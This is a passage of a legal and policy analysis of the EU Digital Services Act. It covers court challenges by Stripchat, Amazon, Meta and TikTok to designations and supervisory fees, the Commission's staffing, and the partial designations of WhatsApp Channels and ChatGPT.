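The Commission ended Stripchat's designation on 27 May 2025, after the site had stayed below 45 million users for an uninterrupted year. The extra duties stopped four months later, in late September. The Digital Services Coordinator in Cyprus, where Technius is established, became responsible for supervising the site under the Act's general rules.

The dates are a little odd. To have spent a full year below the threshold by 27 May 2025, Stripchat must have dropped below it by late May 2024, only five months after the Commission designated it on a count of about 62 million. Its audience would have had to fall by more than a quarter in that time, unless the 62 million came from a much earlier period or the later count used a different method. The extra duties began in late April 2024, so the site seems to have been above the threshold for at most about one of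 the seventeen months in which they applied.

At a hearing in November 2025, Technius argued that new data showed Stripchat should never have been designated, according to Brandstätter (2025), *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*. The steep fall in Stripchat's audience gives some reason to doubt the original estimate. But the argument was always difficult in law, because EU courts normally judge a decision on the facts at the time the authority took it, and a small audience in 2025 doesn't prove that the audience was small in 2023.

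The General Court agreed to decide the case even though the designation had ended. Being on the list still had consequences for Technius. In February 2026 it brought a second action, against a supervisory fee the Commission had set the previous November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Technius filed lawsuit seeking annulment of decision imposing supervisory fees to Stripchat*. The Commission had also opened child protection proceedings against Stripchat on the day it removed the site from the list. It continued that case and issued preliminary findings in March 2026, six months after the extra duties had ended.

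## Amazon: whether size can stand in for risk

Amazon reported in February 2023 that its store had more than 45 million monthly users, and it accepted that the store met the test for designation. It challenged the rule itself, arguing that marketplaces don't cause the kind of risk the Act is meant to reduce, however many people use them. Imposing the extra duties on them therefore breached its rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, Amazon argued.

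Amazon sued the Commission on 5 July 2023, with support from the German e-commerce association bevh. The Parliament, the Council and the consumer organisation BEUC took the Commission's side. On 19 November 2025, five judges of the General Court of the European Union dismissed the whole action in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025). The ruling matters beyond Amazon because it means lawmakers have to show very little before they can use size in place of risk.

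### Challenging a law through a designation

A company usually can't ask the EU courts to strike down a regulation directly, but it can challenge a decision addressed to it and argue that the law behind the decision is invalid. This argument is called a plea of illegality. The Commission and BEUC said Amazon was using the plea too broadly. The designation was based on Article 33, but Amazon was actually objecting to the duties in Articles 34 to 43, which follow from designation and aren't the legal basis for it.

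The judges let Amazon challenge Article 33(1) because that provision subjects large marketplaces to the DSA's duties for very large online platforms. If it were invalid, Amazon's designation would be invalid too.

The Commission won the case but has appealed on this point, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). If the Commission's appeal succeeds, a designated company may have to wait until the Commission enforces a duty against it before it can argue that the duty is unlawful. Amazon has appealed too, as Tar (2026) reported in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*.

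### What makes a risk systemic

The Digital Services Act lists systemic risks but doesn't define the term. Amazon borrowed a definition from finance, where one bank's failure can bring down others because they owe each other money. Marketplaces have no such links. If one fills up with fake handbags, the problem doesn't spread to the others, so in Amazon's view marketplaces don't form a system and can't pose a systemic risk.

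The judges replied that the Digital Services Act is about risks to society as a whole that could affect a significant part of the EU's population, whether or not platforms depend on each other. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2026) describes this as the first judgment to clarify the term "systemic risk". Irene Kamara of Tilburg Law School told Courthouse News that the test "focuses on who may be harmed".

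This reading makes the threshold much easier to defend, but it also makes the argument nearly circular. If a risk is systemic because it can reach a large share of the population, then a service used by 10% of the population poses a systemic risk by definition, as long as something on it could do harm.

Amazon also argued that advertisements and customer reviews on a marketplace are mostly about products, so they pose no risk to elections, public health or children's rights. The judges pointed to Amazon's own advertising rules, which ban political campaigns, religious advocacy, discriminatory content and pictures of children cycling without helmets. Amazon conceded that illegal goods could turn up on marketplaces, but said this was more likely on small ones, because large ones have a reputation to protect. It claimed that dangerous products would not spread faster on a platform with more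 users, but gave no evidence.

The advertising rules are weak evidence of a large risk, because almost any site that lets outsiders post has similar rules, even a tiny one. But the judges needed to find only that a risk was possible. They held that lawmakers made no manifest error in considering that marketplaces with 45 million users "may give rise to" various systemic risks.

### A wide margin for lawmakers

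The judges agreed with Amazon that the extra duties interfere with its freedom to conduct a business, because they can cost a lot, affect how a company organises its work and require complex technical changes. Such an interference is lawful if it has a basis in legislation, leaves the core of the freedom intact and is proportionate to a legitimate aim.

Amazon lost on proportionality. Where lawmakers make political, economic and social choices that involve complex assessments, EU courts intervene only if a measure is "manifestly inappropriate" for its aim. This is more lenient than asking whether a milder measure could do the same job, so the judges said a measure doesn't breach proportionality merely because a less restrictive option exists. On this standard, the Commission didn't have to prove that Amazon's store was dangerous, or even that large marketplaces are on average more dangerous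 than small ones.

The judges considered Amazon's alternatives anyway. They rejected leaving marketplaces out altogether because marketplaces can cause several of the listed risks. Another alternative was to assess each service's effect on society and the economy as well as its size. The Commission had rejected this before it proposed the law, because of legal uncertainty and the same delay and expense that the court had cited against Zalando. Amazon replied that so few services are designated that the extra work would be small compared with the costs for the companies. That's a reasonable point, since the Commission has designated fewer than thirty. But neither Amazon nor bevh denied that the process would take longer and cost more, and the judges rejected the alternative on that basis.

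Amazon also suggested a presumption like the one in the Digital Markets Act, under which a company above certain thresholds can argue that the law should not apply to it. The judges considered this only together with the case-by-case criteria, which is probably the weakest part of their reasoning. A presumption needn't cause delay, because the extra duties could apply while a company makes its argument. The company would have to gather the evidence, but officials would still have to review it, and Amazon would surely have submitted a lot.

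On costs, Amazon argued that the Commission's impact assessment, the study that accompanied the proposed law, was unreliable. The judges replied that an impact assessment does not bind lawmakers, so mistakes in it would not by themselves make the law disproportionate. They also noted that neither Amazon nor bevh had estimated the cost of changing their computer systems, and added that the aim of protecting consumers can justify even significant costs.

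### Equal treatment and the other rights

The principle of equal treatment forbids lawmakers to treat like cases differently or different cases alike without a good reason. Amazon argued that the threshold did both, because it grouped marketplaces with social networks and search engines and separated large marketplaces from small ones that sell the same things. On the first complaint, the judges pointed to their finding that marketplaces can cause many of the same risks as those other services. On the second, they said that a marketplace with 45 million users can expose a significant part of the EU to illegal content. They added that even if large marketplaces had checked their listings well so far, this would not rule out future harm, as the same court had told Zalando.

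Amazon's best example was a platform that operates in one country. Only Germany, France, Italy and Spain have more than 45 million inhabitants, so in the other 23 member states a platform could have the entire population as users and still escape designation. Such a platform could greatly affect a national election. The judges replied that the EU has a democratic process too, and that a platform in a single country is less likely to create risks at EU level. This is a correct reading of a law about EU-wide risk, but it does little for a small country, which must rely on the authority in the platform's home state.

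Amazon also objected that the duties don't apply to an ordinary online shop, however large. The judges saw a difference between the two, because Amazon spreads listings from several million sellers and can't know what all of them contain. Unlike a shop, a platform can therefore help spread illegal content without knowing it and without being liable.

The other three rights took up less of the dispute:

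- **Property.** Amazon offered no real argument that the duties interfered with its property. The judges said that administrative burdens don't take a platform away from its owner.
- **Freedom of expression.** The duty to offer recommendations without profiling limits how Amazon can present products, which counts as commercial expression. The judges found the limit justified because customers can choose either version, and Amazon may keep its profiled recommendations as the other option.
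- **Confidentiality.** The Charter's right to private life also covers business information. Publishing details of advertisements and giving data to researchers interfere with this right, but the judges considered the safeguards sufficient. An individual who doesn't want to appear in the public record can advertise through a company, they suggested.

### The fight over the advertising repository

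The day after it sued, Amazon asked the General Court to suspend two duties until the judgment: to offer recommendations that don't use profiling, and to compile and publish a repository of the advertisements on its store. The court granted a short suspension on 28 July 2023 while it considered the request.

Amazon argued that customers who turned off profiling would see irrelevant products, blame the store and never come back. In *Amazon Services Europe v Commission*, an order of 27 September 2023, the president of the General Court of the European Union rejected this as speculative, because customers would decide for themselves and Amazon was free to explain the consequences and how to switch back.

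The president was more sympathetic to Amazon about the repository. Amazon said that publication would reveal its advertisers' strategies to their competitors, and that winning in court later could not make the information secret again. He accepted that the harm would probably be serious and irreparable, and that the legal challenge deserved a full examination. He weighed the interests on each side and put Amazon's first, so the company had to compile the repository but did not have to make it public.

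The Commission appealed, and six months later the vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed the decision. His order, *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024), first deals with a procedural mistake by the lower court, which had invited Amazon to make further arguments about confidentiality and then relied on them without letting the Commission reply. The vice-president set the suspension aside for this reason and decided Amazon's request for suspension himself.

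The appeal judge agreed with the lower court that the challenge was serious and the harm probably irreparable, because nobody could trace who had read Amazon's secrets or calculate the company's losses. But he weighed the competing interests differently. Winning the case would still be useful to Amazon, he reasoned, because the repository is constantly updated and the company could then keep its new campaigns out of it. Advertising brought in only 7% of Amazon's revenue, and nothing suggested that publication threatened the company's existence or long-term development.

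However, a suspension could delay the Act's aims for years. The Commission had not claimed that the delay would defeat those aims permanently, but the vice-president thought it might let threats to fundamental rights persist and grow. A suspension would also subject Amazon to lighter rules than other designated platforms, which could distort competition. The vice-president refused both the suspension and Amazon's request for 28 days to comply.

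Other companies will find this standard hard to meet, because a company large enough to be designated will rarely be able to show that a single duty endangers its survival. Amazon spent almost twenty months under the publication duty before the General Court decided whether the duty was lawful.

The judges expected more proof from Amazon in the main case than in the interim dispute, where the vice-president had to presume that the information was confidential. Amazon now had to show that publishing it would put advertisers off, and the judges found no evidence of this. Amazon's economic study cited research from 1953 on what makes an advertisement successful, and the judges weren't convinced that this research applied to online platforms.

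### Small services that do great harm

The size threshold can be legally valid and still be a poor proxy for risk. The obvious criticism is that some small services are much more dangerous than large ones. Amazon made this argument about counterfeit and unsafe goods, but a death on the Australian streaming site Kick is a starker example.

Raphaël Graven, a French streamer known as Jean Pormanove, died on 18 August 2025 during a live broadcast on Kick that had lasted almost 300 hours. According to *Humiliation, Abuse, and Death Live on Air* (2025), a University of Birmingham article, thousands of people had watched him being abused on camera for twelve days, and the abuse made money as it was broadcast. The Commission has never designated Kick as a very large online platform.

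Supporters of the threshold can fairly reply that reach multiplies harm. If one in 10,000 users of a marketplace with 100 million users buys a dangerous phone charger in a given year, that is 10,000 people. Even at twenty times that rate, one in 500, a marketplace with a million users would have only 2,000 such buyers. A service with a million users would have to be 45 times as dangerous per user to do as much harm as one at the 45 million threshold.

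Some small services may well be dangerous enough per user to outweigh their size, but services differ enormously in size. YouTube's 416.6 million users are about 68,000 times the 6,133 that LEGO reported for one of its sites. Danger per user would have to vary by a similar factor to matter as much as size across the whole range. Size is a much weaker guide to risk close to the threshold. A service with 46 million users has only about 5% more than one with 44 million, and the smaller service could easily be twice as dangerous per user.

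The multiplication also works best when the users are the people at risk, as with unsafe chargers. In Graven's case, the person at risk was on the screen. Paying viewers gave the broadcasters a reason to continue, but the abuse would have been just as serious with a tenth as many viewers. A count of users doesn't measure this kind of harm well, nor the harm from sexual images published without consent.

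### Whether national authorities cover the rest

The other reply to the criticism is that services below the threshold still have duties, and that national authorities can enforce them with fines as high as the Commission's. Kick's case counts against this reply. Article 13 of the Act requires a provider with no base in the EU to appoint a legal representative there. According to Mondaq's *The Jean Pormanove Streamer Affair*, Germany's network regulator formally asked Kick to do so in January 2025. On 20 August, two days after Pormanove's death, the French media regulator Arcom announced that Kick had a representative in Malta.

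The Malta Communications Authority said in *Designation of a Legal Representative by Kick Streaming Pty Ltd* that it had received no notification of Kick's legal representative. The notification arrived on 29 August, according to the authority's *Statement by the MCA* (2025), and Malta then took responsibility for supervising the site.

France had the legal power to act in the meantime without waiting for Malta, because Article 56 lets every member state supervise a provider that hasn't appointed a representative. The Birmingham article blames the platform, the media regulator, the police and judicial authorities, and political leaders, and argues that the EU's system depends less on sophisticated legislation than on willingness to act.

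After the streamer's death, the Paris prosecutor opened an investigation that included whether Kick had complied with the Digital Services Act (Newman, 2025, *Australia's Kick faces French probe following streamer's live-broadcast death*). The French government also asked a Paris court to act against the site. The court refused to block all of Kick but ordered targeted measures (Blocman, 2026, *Death of live streamer on kick.com*).

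A lower threshold probably would not have saved Graven. Designation would have made the Commission clearly responsible and required Kick to assess its risks every year, but Kick had not properly met even the basic duty to have a representative. The case is stronger evidence against relying on national authorities than against the 45 million threshold.

It does support a further power to designate a smaller service on specific evidence of serious danger. The AI Act lets the Commission do something similar with models below its compute threshold, but the Digital Services Act has no equivalent for platforms. The judges' objection that case-by-case criteria are slow and expensive is much weaker if officials apply them to only two or three services a year. But those decisions would be harder to defend than a count of users, and critics would accuse the Commission of choosing sites for political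 reasons.

### The Commission's review of Article 33

Lawmakers had expected some doubt about the threshold, so they required an early review. The European Commission published it on 17 November 2025, two days before the Amazon judgment. The Commission confirmed the 45 million figure, left the categories of online platform and online search engine unchanged, and said the review was not meant to reopen the Act.

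The Commission concluded that designations should be broad enough to account for services that increasingly mix functions. AI services can also fall under the extra duties if they qualify as online platforms or search engines and have enough users.

The Commission, like the judges, defended the threshold on the basis of reach. It cited the Act's reasoning that violations by a very large service can affect many people in several countries and be especially hard to detect. The Commission didn't mention small, high-risk services in its discussion of Article 33, although Graven had died three months earlier.

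## Meta and TikTok: who sets the counting method and who pays for supervision

Under Article 43 of the Digital Services Act, providers of designated services pay a yearly fee for their own supervision, based partly on their number of users. Before any cap, the share of the bill for a service with 200 million users is twice that for a service with 100 million, although both have the same duties. Meta and TikTok therefore had a reason to challenge how the Commission counted their users, even though Facebook, Instagram and TikTok are far above the 45 million threshold. Both companies won their cases in September 2025 but have not been refunded.

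### How the Commission divides the bill

The fees must cover everything the Commission expects to spend on designating and supervising these services. That includes investigations, databases and support for the European Board for Digital Services, where the national coordinators meet. The Commission collects the money at the end of one year to pay for the next. If it spends more or less than it expected, it adjusts a later bill to make up the difference.

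*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out the calculation. The European Commission first divides the expected costs among the services according to their number of users and how many days of the year they were designated. It then applies the Digital Services Act's cap, which limits each provider's payment to 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year. If the provider belongs to a group, the whole group's income counts. The Commission divides any amount above the cap among the other providers, again in proportion to their users, until the full cost is covered.

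Suppose supervision costs €10 million and there are only two providers, Alpha and Beta, with 100 million users each. Each one's share before the cap is €5 million. Alpha's group made a profit of €30 billion, so its cap is €15 million. Beta made a loss, so its cap is zero, and Alpha pays the whole €10 million.

A third provider, Gamma, makes the example more realistic. It has 50 million users and a profit of €5 billion.

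| Provider | Users, in millions | Cap, in € million | Share by users alone | After Beta's share moves | Final fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 100 | 15 | 4 | 6.67 | 7.5 |
| Beta | 100 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamma | 50 | 2.5 | 2 | 3.33 | 2.5 |

Alpha and Gamma split Beta's €4 million two to one, because Alpha has twice as many users as Gamma. Gamma's share would take it over its cap, so Alpha also pays the €0.83 million excess. Alpha, which has 40% of the users, ends up paying 75% of the bill.

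The cap probably limits the fees of many providers. The fees charged in 2024 totalled €58.2 million, or about €2.3 million for each of the 25 services then on the list. A company with one service of average size would reach its cap before paying that much unless its group made a profit of at least €4.7 billion a year. Most of the money must therefore come from a few very profitable groups.

Some respondents to the Commission's consultation on these rules questioned the use of profit. The European Commission's explanatory memorandum to the regulation (2023) says that lawmakers had already chosen the cap, as a measure of what a provider can afford. Using the whole group's profit also stops a company from lowering its fee by moving a platform into a low-earning subsidiary, and the cap suits non-profit providers, such as the foundation behind Wikipedia. These are fair points, but a loss-making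 platform can take as much work to supervise as a profitable one, so the fee is closer to a tax on successful companies than to a charge for the work each service causes.

The European Commission's yearly cost reports, the first of which was *The overall annual costs incurred for the fulfilment of the Commission's tasks* (2024), give the total but not each provider's fee. Judging by the fee formula, the main payers are probably Google, which has five designated services, and Meta. Both have sued over their fees. Meta paid its 2024 fee eight days late, with interest, according to the Commission's 2025 cost report.

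Because the Commission collects the fee a year ahead, a service can be charged for a year in which it has no extra duties, or have extra duties before it first pays. In November 2025 the Commission charged Stripchat towards the costs of 2026, although the site's extra duties had ended that September. A new service joins the calculation in the year its extra duties begin. For ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox that year is 2027, so they should first pay at the end of 2027, towards the costs of 2028.

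### Why the Court annulled the fee decisions

The fee formula needs a user figure for every service, but the figures that providers publish are not well suited to it because providers count users in different ways. An error in the count shifts part of the bill from one company to another, even when the service is far above the threshold. If two services of equal size share a bill of €10 million and the method overstates one service's user count by 20%, that service pays €5.45 million instead of €5 million, and its competitor pays €4.55 million.

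The Commission set the first fees using one method for all services, based on data from outside firms. It attached a description of the method to the decisions it sent to providers in November 2023. Meta sued in February 2024, and TikTok brought its own case.

On 10 September 2025, the General Court annulled the decisions setting the supervisory fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission's decisions setting the supervisory fee* (2025) explains that the Commission should have adopted the counting method in a delegated act rather than in implementing decisions, because the method was "an essential and indispensable element" of the fee.

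A delegated act adds general rules to a law, and Parliament or the Council can block it. An implementing act applies rules that already exist, for instance by setting what one company owes this year. Committees of national representatives can oversee implementing acts, but Parliament has no veto over them. Article 43 calls for delegated acts to set the method of calculating the fee and yearly implementing acts to set the amount each provider must pay.

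The Commission adopted a delegated regulation containing the fee formula in March 2023. But for the number of users, the regulation refers only to "the available information". The Commission didn't explain how it would turn outside data into a user count until it sent out the bills, and by then neither Parliament nor the Council could object.

The Commission had some warning of the problem. Eleven organisations and individuals responded to its consultation on the draft regulation, and inconsistent counting of users was a recurring topic. The Commission answered in its memorandum that the Act had already settled most of the issues they raised. It also described the fee calculation as a "standardised and non-discretionary mathematical formula", which is true of the formula itself, although someone still had to choose how to count the users that go into it.

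A week before these judgments, the same court had ruled that the lack of an official counting method did not make Zalando's designation unlawful. Two differences help reconcile the results. Article 33, on designation, allows but does not require the Commission to set a counting method by delegated act, while Article 43 requires a delegated act on how to calculate the fee. The Commission had also based Zalando's designation on the company's own published total, whereas for the fees it devised its own method and applied it to everyone.

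The judges annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok but kept them in effect for the time being, because they found no error that affected the companies' obligation to pay for 2023. The Commission has up to twelve months after the judgments become final to adopt the method properly and issue new decisions, which could set much the same fees.

The ruling could still matter to other companies. A method set in a delegated act would be public before companies were billed, and Parliament and the Council could reject it if they thought it unfair. The method would probably influence designations too, because the Commission accepts that "active recipients" should mean the same thing for the fee as for the designation threshold.

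### What the Commission has done since

The Commission appealed the Meta judgment to the Court of Justice on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*. It is also appealing the TikTok judgment, as Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Meta, TikTok facing EU Commission appeal against supervisory fee court ruling*. A judgment under appeal isn't final, so the twelve months have not started.

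The Commission set new fees in November 2025, two months after losing in court, and every provider paid by the end of that year. But more of them are suing. The European Commission's 2026 cost report lists eleven pending cases: two over the 2023 fees, three over the 2024 fees and six over the 2025 fees. Meta and TikTok have challenged the fees for all three years, Google those for 2024 and 2025, and Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat those for 2025. The September judgments may well have encouraged the newcomers, since any later decision that contains its own counting method could have the same defect.

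By the summer of 2026, the Commission had not adopted a delegated act on counting users. MLex's *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* reported that companies might have to wait longer for one. In August, *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (Brandstätter, 2026) argued that the lack of a clear method could determine whether smaller services, and those that mix several functions, cross the threshold.

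The Commission has had the power to write a method for counting users since the Act took effect in November 2022. There is a case for waiting longer, because the Court of Justice may soon say more about how to count users, in Zalando's appeal and in the fee cases, and the Commission might then have to replace its method.

### Whether there are enough people to do the work

The fee lets the Commission charge providers for the staff it needs, which removes lack of money as a common excuse for weak supervision. Hiring those staff has been harder than funding them. In the table, a post means one person working full time for a year on the tasks the fee covers, excluding time spent on other parts of the Act.

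| Year | Fees charged in advance for that year, in € million | Actual spending, in € million | Average full-time posts | Designated services at year end | Posts per service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None (EU budget paid) | 26.1 | 36 | 22 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 45.2 | 45.8 | 81 | 25 | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 58.2 | 42.6 | 138 | 24 | 5.8 |
| 2026 | 54.8 | – | 270 (target) | 28 (early December) | 9.6 |
| 2027 | 42.9 (estimate) | – | 270 (target) | – | – |

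The spending for 2023 includes the last six weeks of 2022. The targets come from the 2025 and 2026 editions of the European Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation*.

Staffing has improved, with the number of posts per service more than tripling in two years to nearly six in 2025. Not all of these posts are for investigators, because they also cover IT, administration and the Board's secretariat. A lower threshold would spread the same staff across more services. If the list had been twice as long in 2025, there would have been fewer than three posts per service.

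The Commission has repeatedly hired more slowly than it planned. Digital Watch's *Commissioner for Internet Market draws out EU's plan* described an early plan to have more than 100 full-time staff by 2024, but the average for that year was 81 posts. In 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the Act, told the European Parliament that staff would double from 100 to 200 by the end of the year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU doubles down on defending democracy with digital law*. The Commission recruited 80 people in 2025, too few to reach 200 even if nobody had left. Only 54 joined the department that enforces the Act, and the other 26 went to the Commission's offices in member states.

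The Commission had enough money for supervision but could not hire supervisors fast enough. In 2025 it spent €15.7 million less than it had collected for the year, more than a quarter of the total, and about half of the gap was unspent staff costs. It is deducting the surplus from the providers' fees due at the end of 2026, which is why they are so much lower.

Most of the new posts have gone to contract agents, who cost the Commission about half as much as permanent officials and temporary agents. Contract posts rose from 43 in 2024 to 92 in 2025, while posts for officials and temporary agents rose from 31 to 34 combined. Euronews reported that when the Commission advertised for 60 more people in April 2025, it was looking for data scientists and researchers as well as lawyers. Contract agents may be just as good at the work, but cases against large companies can last for years, and a recently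 hired team has few people who remember how the older cases began.

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in Seville, part of the Joint Research Centre, also gives the Commission scientific and technical advice on the extra duties, such as how a platform's algorithms decide what people see. Before the centre opened, Innovation Origins reported that it would have 30 experts, ten of whom the Commission had already hired. These experts are probably in addition to the posts in the table, since the Commission pays for the centre's support through a separate agreement.

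Those payments fell from €7 million in 2024 to €1 million in 2025. In 2025 the Commission paid five times as much to the EU's intellectual property office for expertise on counterfeits and similar risks. The fall may only reflect when the agreements were signed, or the enforcement department may now have more technical staff of its own. If the centre is doing less, that would be worrying, because the system relies on checking what companies say about their algorithms.

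The target of 270 posts for 2026 is almost double the 2025 average, but the Commission doesn't seem to expect to fill them all for the whole year. It budgeted €34.8 million for staff in 2026, which would pay for about 217 people working all year if the mix of officials, contract agents and national experts stayed the same as in 2025. The 2027 budget would pay for about 246. The Commission prepared the 2027 budget two months before it designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, so the providers already on the list will pay for the first year of supervising those three services.

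## WhatsApp and ChatGPT: services that fit the categories only in part

The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 and ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in August 2026, but the Digital Services Act may cover only part of each service. Lawmakers excluded private messaging from the Act's definition of a platform, which settles the boundary for WhatsApp. Nobody has yet decided which parts of ChatGPT the Act covers, so it isn't clear how much of the product the Commission will supervise.

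### WhatsApp Channels

Most people use WhatsApp, which Meta owns, to exchange private messages. Its Channels feature is closer to social media, because a newspaper or a politician can post updates there for anyone on WhatsApp to follow. The European Commission therefore called WhatsApp a "hybrid service" when designating it a very large online platform on 26 January 2026. The designation covers Channels but not private messages and calls.

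Only people who use Channels count towards the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *Social Links* reports that the Commission's Thomas Regnier put their number at about 46.8 million a month in the second half of 2024. That is 4% above the threshold, so a small error in separating them from people who only send messages could have changed the outcome. Agence Europe's *WhatsApp named 26th Very Large Online Platform by DSA* reported that the Commission began a technical check of this separation. Reuters' *EU to make WhatsApp more responsible for tackling harmful content* (2026) gives an average of 51.7 million for the next half-year, which left more room for error. By November 2025 the Commission had written to Meta about the coming designation, according to Bloomberg's *WhatsApp Set to Face Stricter Content Moderation Rules in the EU* (2025).

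The designation came almost 13 months after the end of the first six-month period above the threshold, and the extra duties began in mid-May 2026. The Commission designated Shein less than three months after the company's first report, but no plausible correction would have brought Shein's count of 108 million users below the threshold.

Meta must now assess the risks of Channels, presumably including how easily followers can forward a post to a private group. The platform rules don't cover what people do with the post inside the group. There are good reasons to leave private correspondence alone, but some of the harm that starts in a channel will happen in private groups, where the Commission can't examine it.

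### How ChatGPT came to be designated

OpenAI publishes EU user numbers only for ChatGPT search, the feature that looks things up on the web.

| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users, in millions | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2024 | 11.2 | 0.25 |
| 31 March 2025 | 41.3 | 0.92 |
| 30 September 2025 | 120.4 | 2.7 |
| 31 March 2026 | 159.1 | 3.5 |
| 30 September 2026 | 185.6 | 4.1 |

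The first figure comes from an archived OpenAI page, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. The latest is on OpenAI's current page, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. When the 41.3 million figure came out in 2025, the trade site Search Engine Land described ChatGPT search as "still dwarfed by Google Search". ChatGPT search now has about half as many users as the 364 million that the Commission lists for Google Search, and well over the 119 million it lists for Bing.

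OpenAI published the 120.4 million figure on 22 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*, and the Commission said it was assessing the figure. Digital Watch's *EU moves closer to decision on ChatGPT oversight* reported that officials would consider how the service operates as well as its size, and would consult national authorities. The Commission aimed to finish in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. It missed that target by five months. It was still deciding in late April, when OpenAI reported about 159 million users, as Brandstätter (2026) noted in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*.

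On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and the extra duties are to apply by January 2027. It was the first generative AI service in this tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The Commission explained the designation publicly in two sentences of its press release. It described ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and concluded that ChatGPT is a hybrid service that qualifies as a search engine. The decision was still unpublished on 6 November, according to the Commission's list.

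The designation came ten months after OpenAI's announcement, which is a little surprising because OpenAI had already more or less accepted the search engine label. Article 24 requires user figures only from online platforms and search engines, and OpenAI had been publishing them. According to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), the Commission and OpenAI's own transparency reports had treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024.

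### Search engine, platform, both or neither

The case for calling ChatGPT a search engine is strongest when it searches the web. The Act's definition covers a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that a written summary with links is one such format. In their view, it doesn't matter that outside companies supply some of the search results or that some websites opt out. Google's index is also incomplete, with about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages.

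They also cite recital 119 of the AI Act, where lawmakers wrote that AI systems may be used to provide search engines and gave the example of a chatbot that searches the web and combines what it finds into a single answer. The recital is good evidence that the Parliament and the Council saw no obstacle to this reading, although a recital in a later law can't amend the Digital Services Act.

Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) reaches the same result by looking at what the service does for its users rather than how it works. It also treats the economic effects of chatbots, such as news sites losing visitors, as evidence for the classification. That step is hard to accept, because the Act requires a risk assessment only after designation, and the General Court has upheld that sequence against both Zalando and Amazon.

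The most awkward objection is that a search engine must be an "intermediary service", but the Act doesn't assign search engines to any of its three types of intermediary. These are services that only transmit information, services that keep temporary copies to speed up transmission, and hosts, which store information for their users. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines are hosts because they store people's queries. They also discuss a 2023 paper in which Hacker and colleagues argued that generative AI models are not hosts, since the model produces the text the user asks for. That paper relied on *L'Oréal v eBay*, the judgment that Zalando later cited without success.

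*L'Oréal* has been weaker support for this view since the Zalando ruling, but the factual point still holds. Zalando's merchants supplied at least part of every listing, whereas a person using ChatGPT may supply only a question. Lorente and Gardhouse concede that ChatGPT's answers don't meet the definition of hosting. They rely instead on the prompts, which ChatGPT stores so that people can return to a conversation, and they treat that storage as implicitly requested by the user. By that reasoning a great many websites would be hosts, since most sites with user accounts keep what people type.

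The same objection might also exclude Google Search, which lawmakers clearly meant to cover, because it may not fit neatly into one of the three types either. Tobias Mast, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), considers the classification reasonable. He points out that the Act was designed for services that carry other people's content. Search engines were already a special case, and chatbots are more of one because they also create content, so he expects some of the rules to fit badly.

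Ordinary conversations don't make ChatGPT a platform, because it doesn't spread them to the public. A user can share one through a link, but other people can't find it by browsing or searching within ChatGPT. Paying users can also set up versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and files, called custom GPTs, and make them available to every registered user. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that custom GPTs do meet the definition of a platform, which seems right. But the number of people who use them is unknown, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether this part of ChatGPT would reach 45 million users by itself.

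Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, warns that calling a chatbot a platform would imply that its answers are somebody else's content, because platforms have legal protection from liability for what their users upload. This is a fair argument against applying the label to the whole chatbot, but a much weaker one against applying it to custom GPTs alone. Like Zalando's website, ChatGPT could be a platform for only part of what it shows, without its answers being treated as users' content.

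Lorente and Gardhouse would classify ChatGPT as both a search engine and a platform, so that OpenAI would have to assess the risks of custom GPTs as well. The Commission has classified it only as a search engine, and seems to use "hybrid" to mean a mixture of search and conversation.

When ChatGPT answers from its training alone, without looking anything up, it is probably neither a search engine nor a platform on the ordinary meaning of the Act's words. The Act's definition of a search engine is about searching websites, and here the model isn't searching any. The definition of a search engine's user is also hard to meet, because that person must see information the service has indexed. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that these answers still amount to search, because the model draws on patterns learned from much of the internet and meets the same need for information. They consider it too formalist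 to insist on a live search. But the definition requires a search, and a service can meet a need for information without one. ChatGPT used search for 46% of queries, according to a 2025 figure they cite, so it answered more than half without searching.

### What OpenAI has to assess

Suppose a teenager asks ChatGPT for research on fasting, and it searches the web and summarises three articles. The teenager then asks for a strict diet plan for the week, and ChatGPT writes one without searching. If the designation covers only ChatGPT's search feature, OpenAI has to assess the risk that the first answer poses to minors, but perhaps not the risk from the second answer, which could easily do more harm.

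Members of the European Parliament have asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two, and whether a split would leave gaps, according to MLex. The answer may depend on the term "related systems" in Article 34, which requires a provider to assess the risks from those systems as well as from its service. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is a related system, and add that the designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. In its press release, the Commission also claimed the power to examine "any related system" where applicable.

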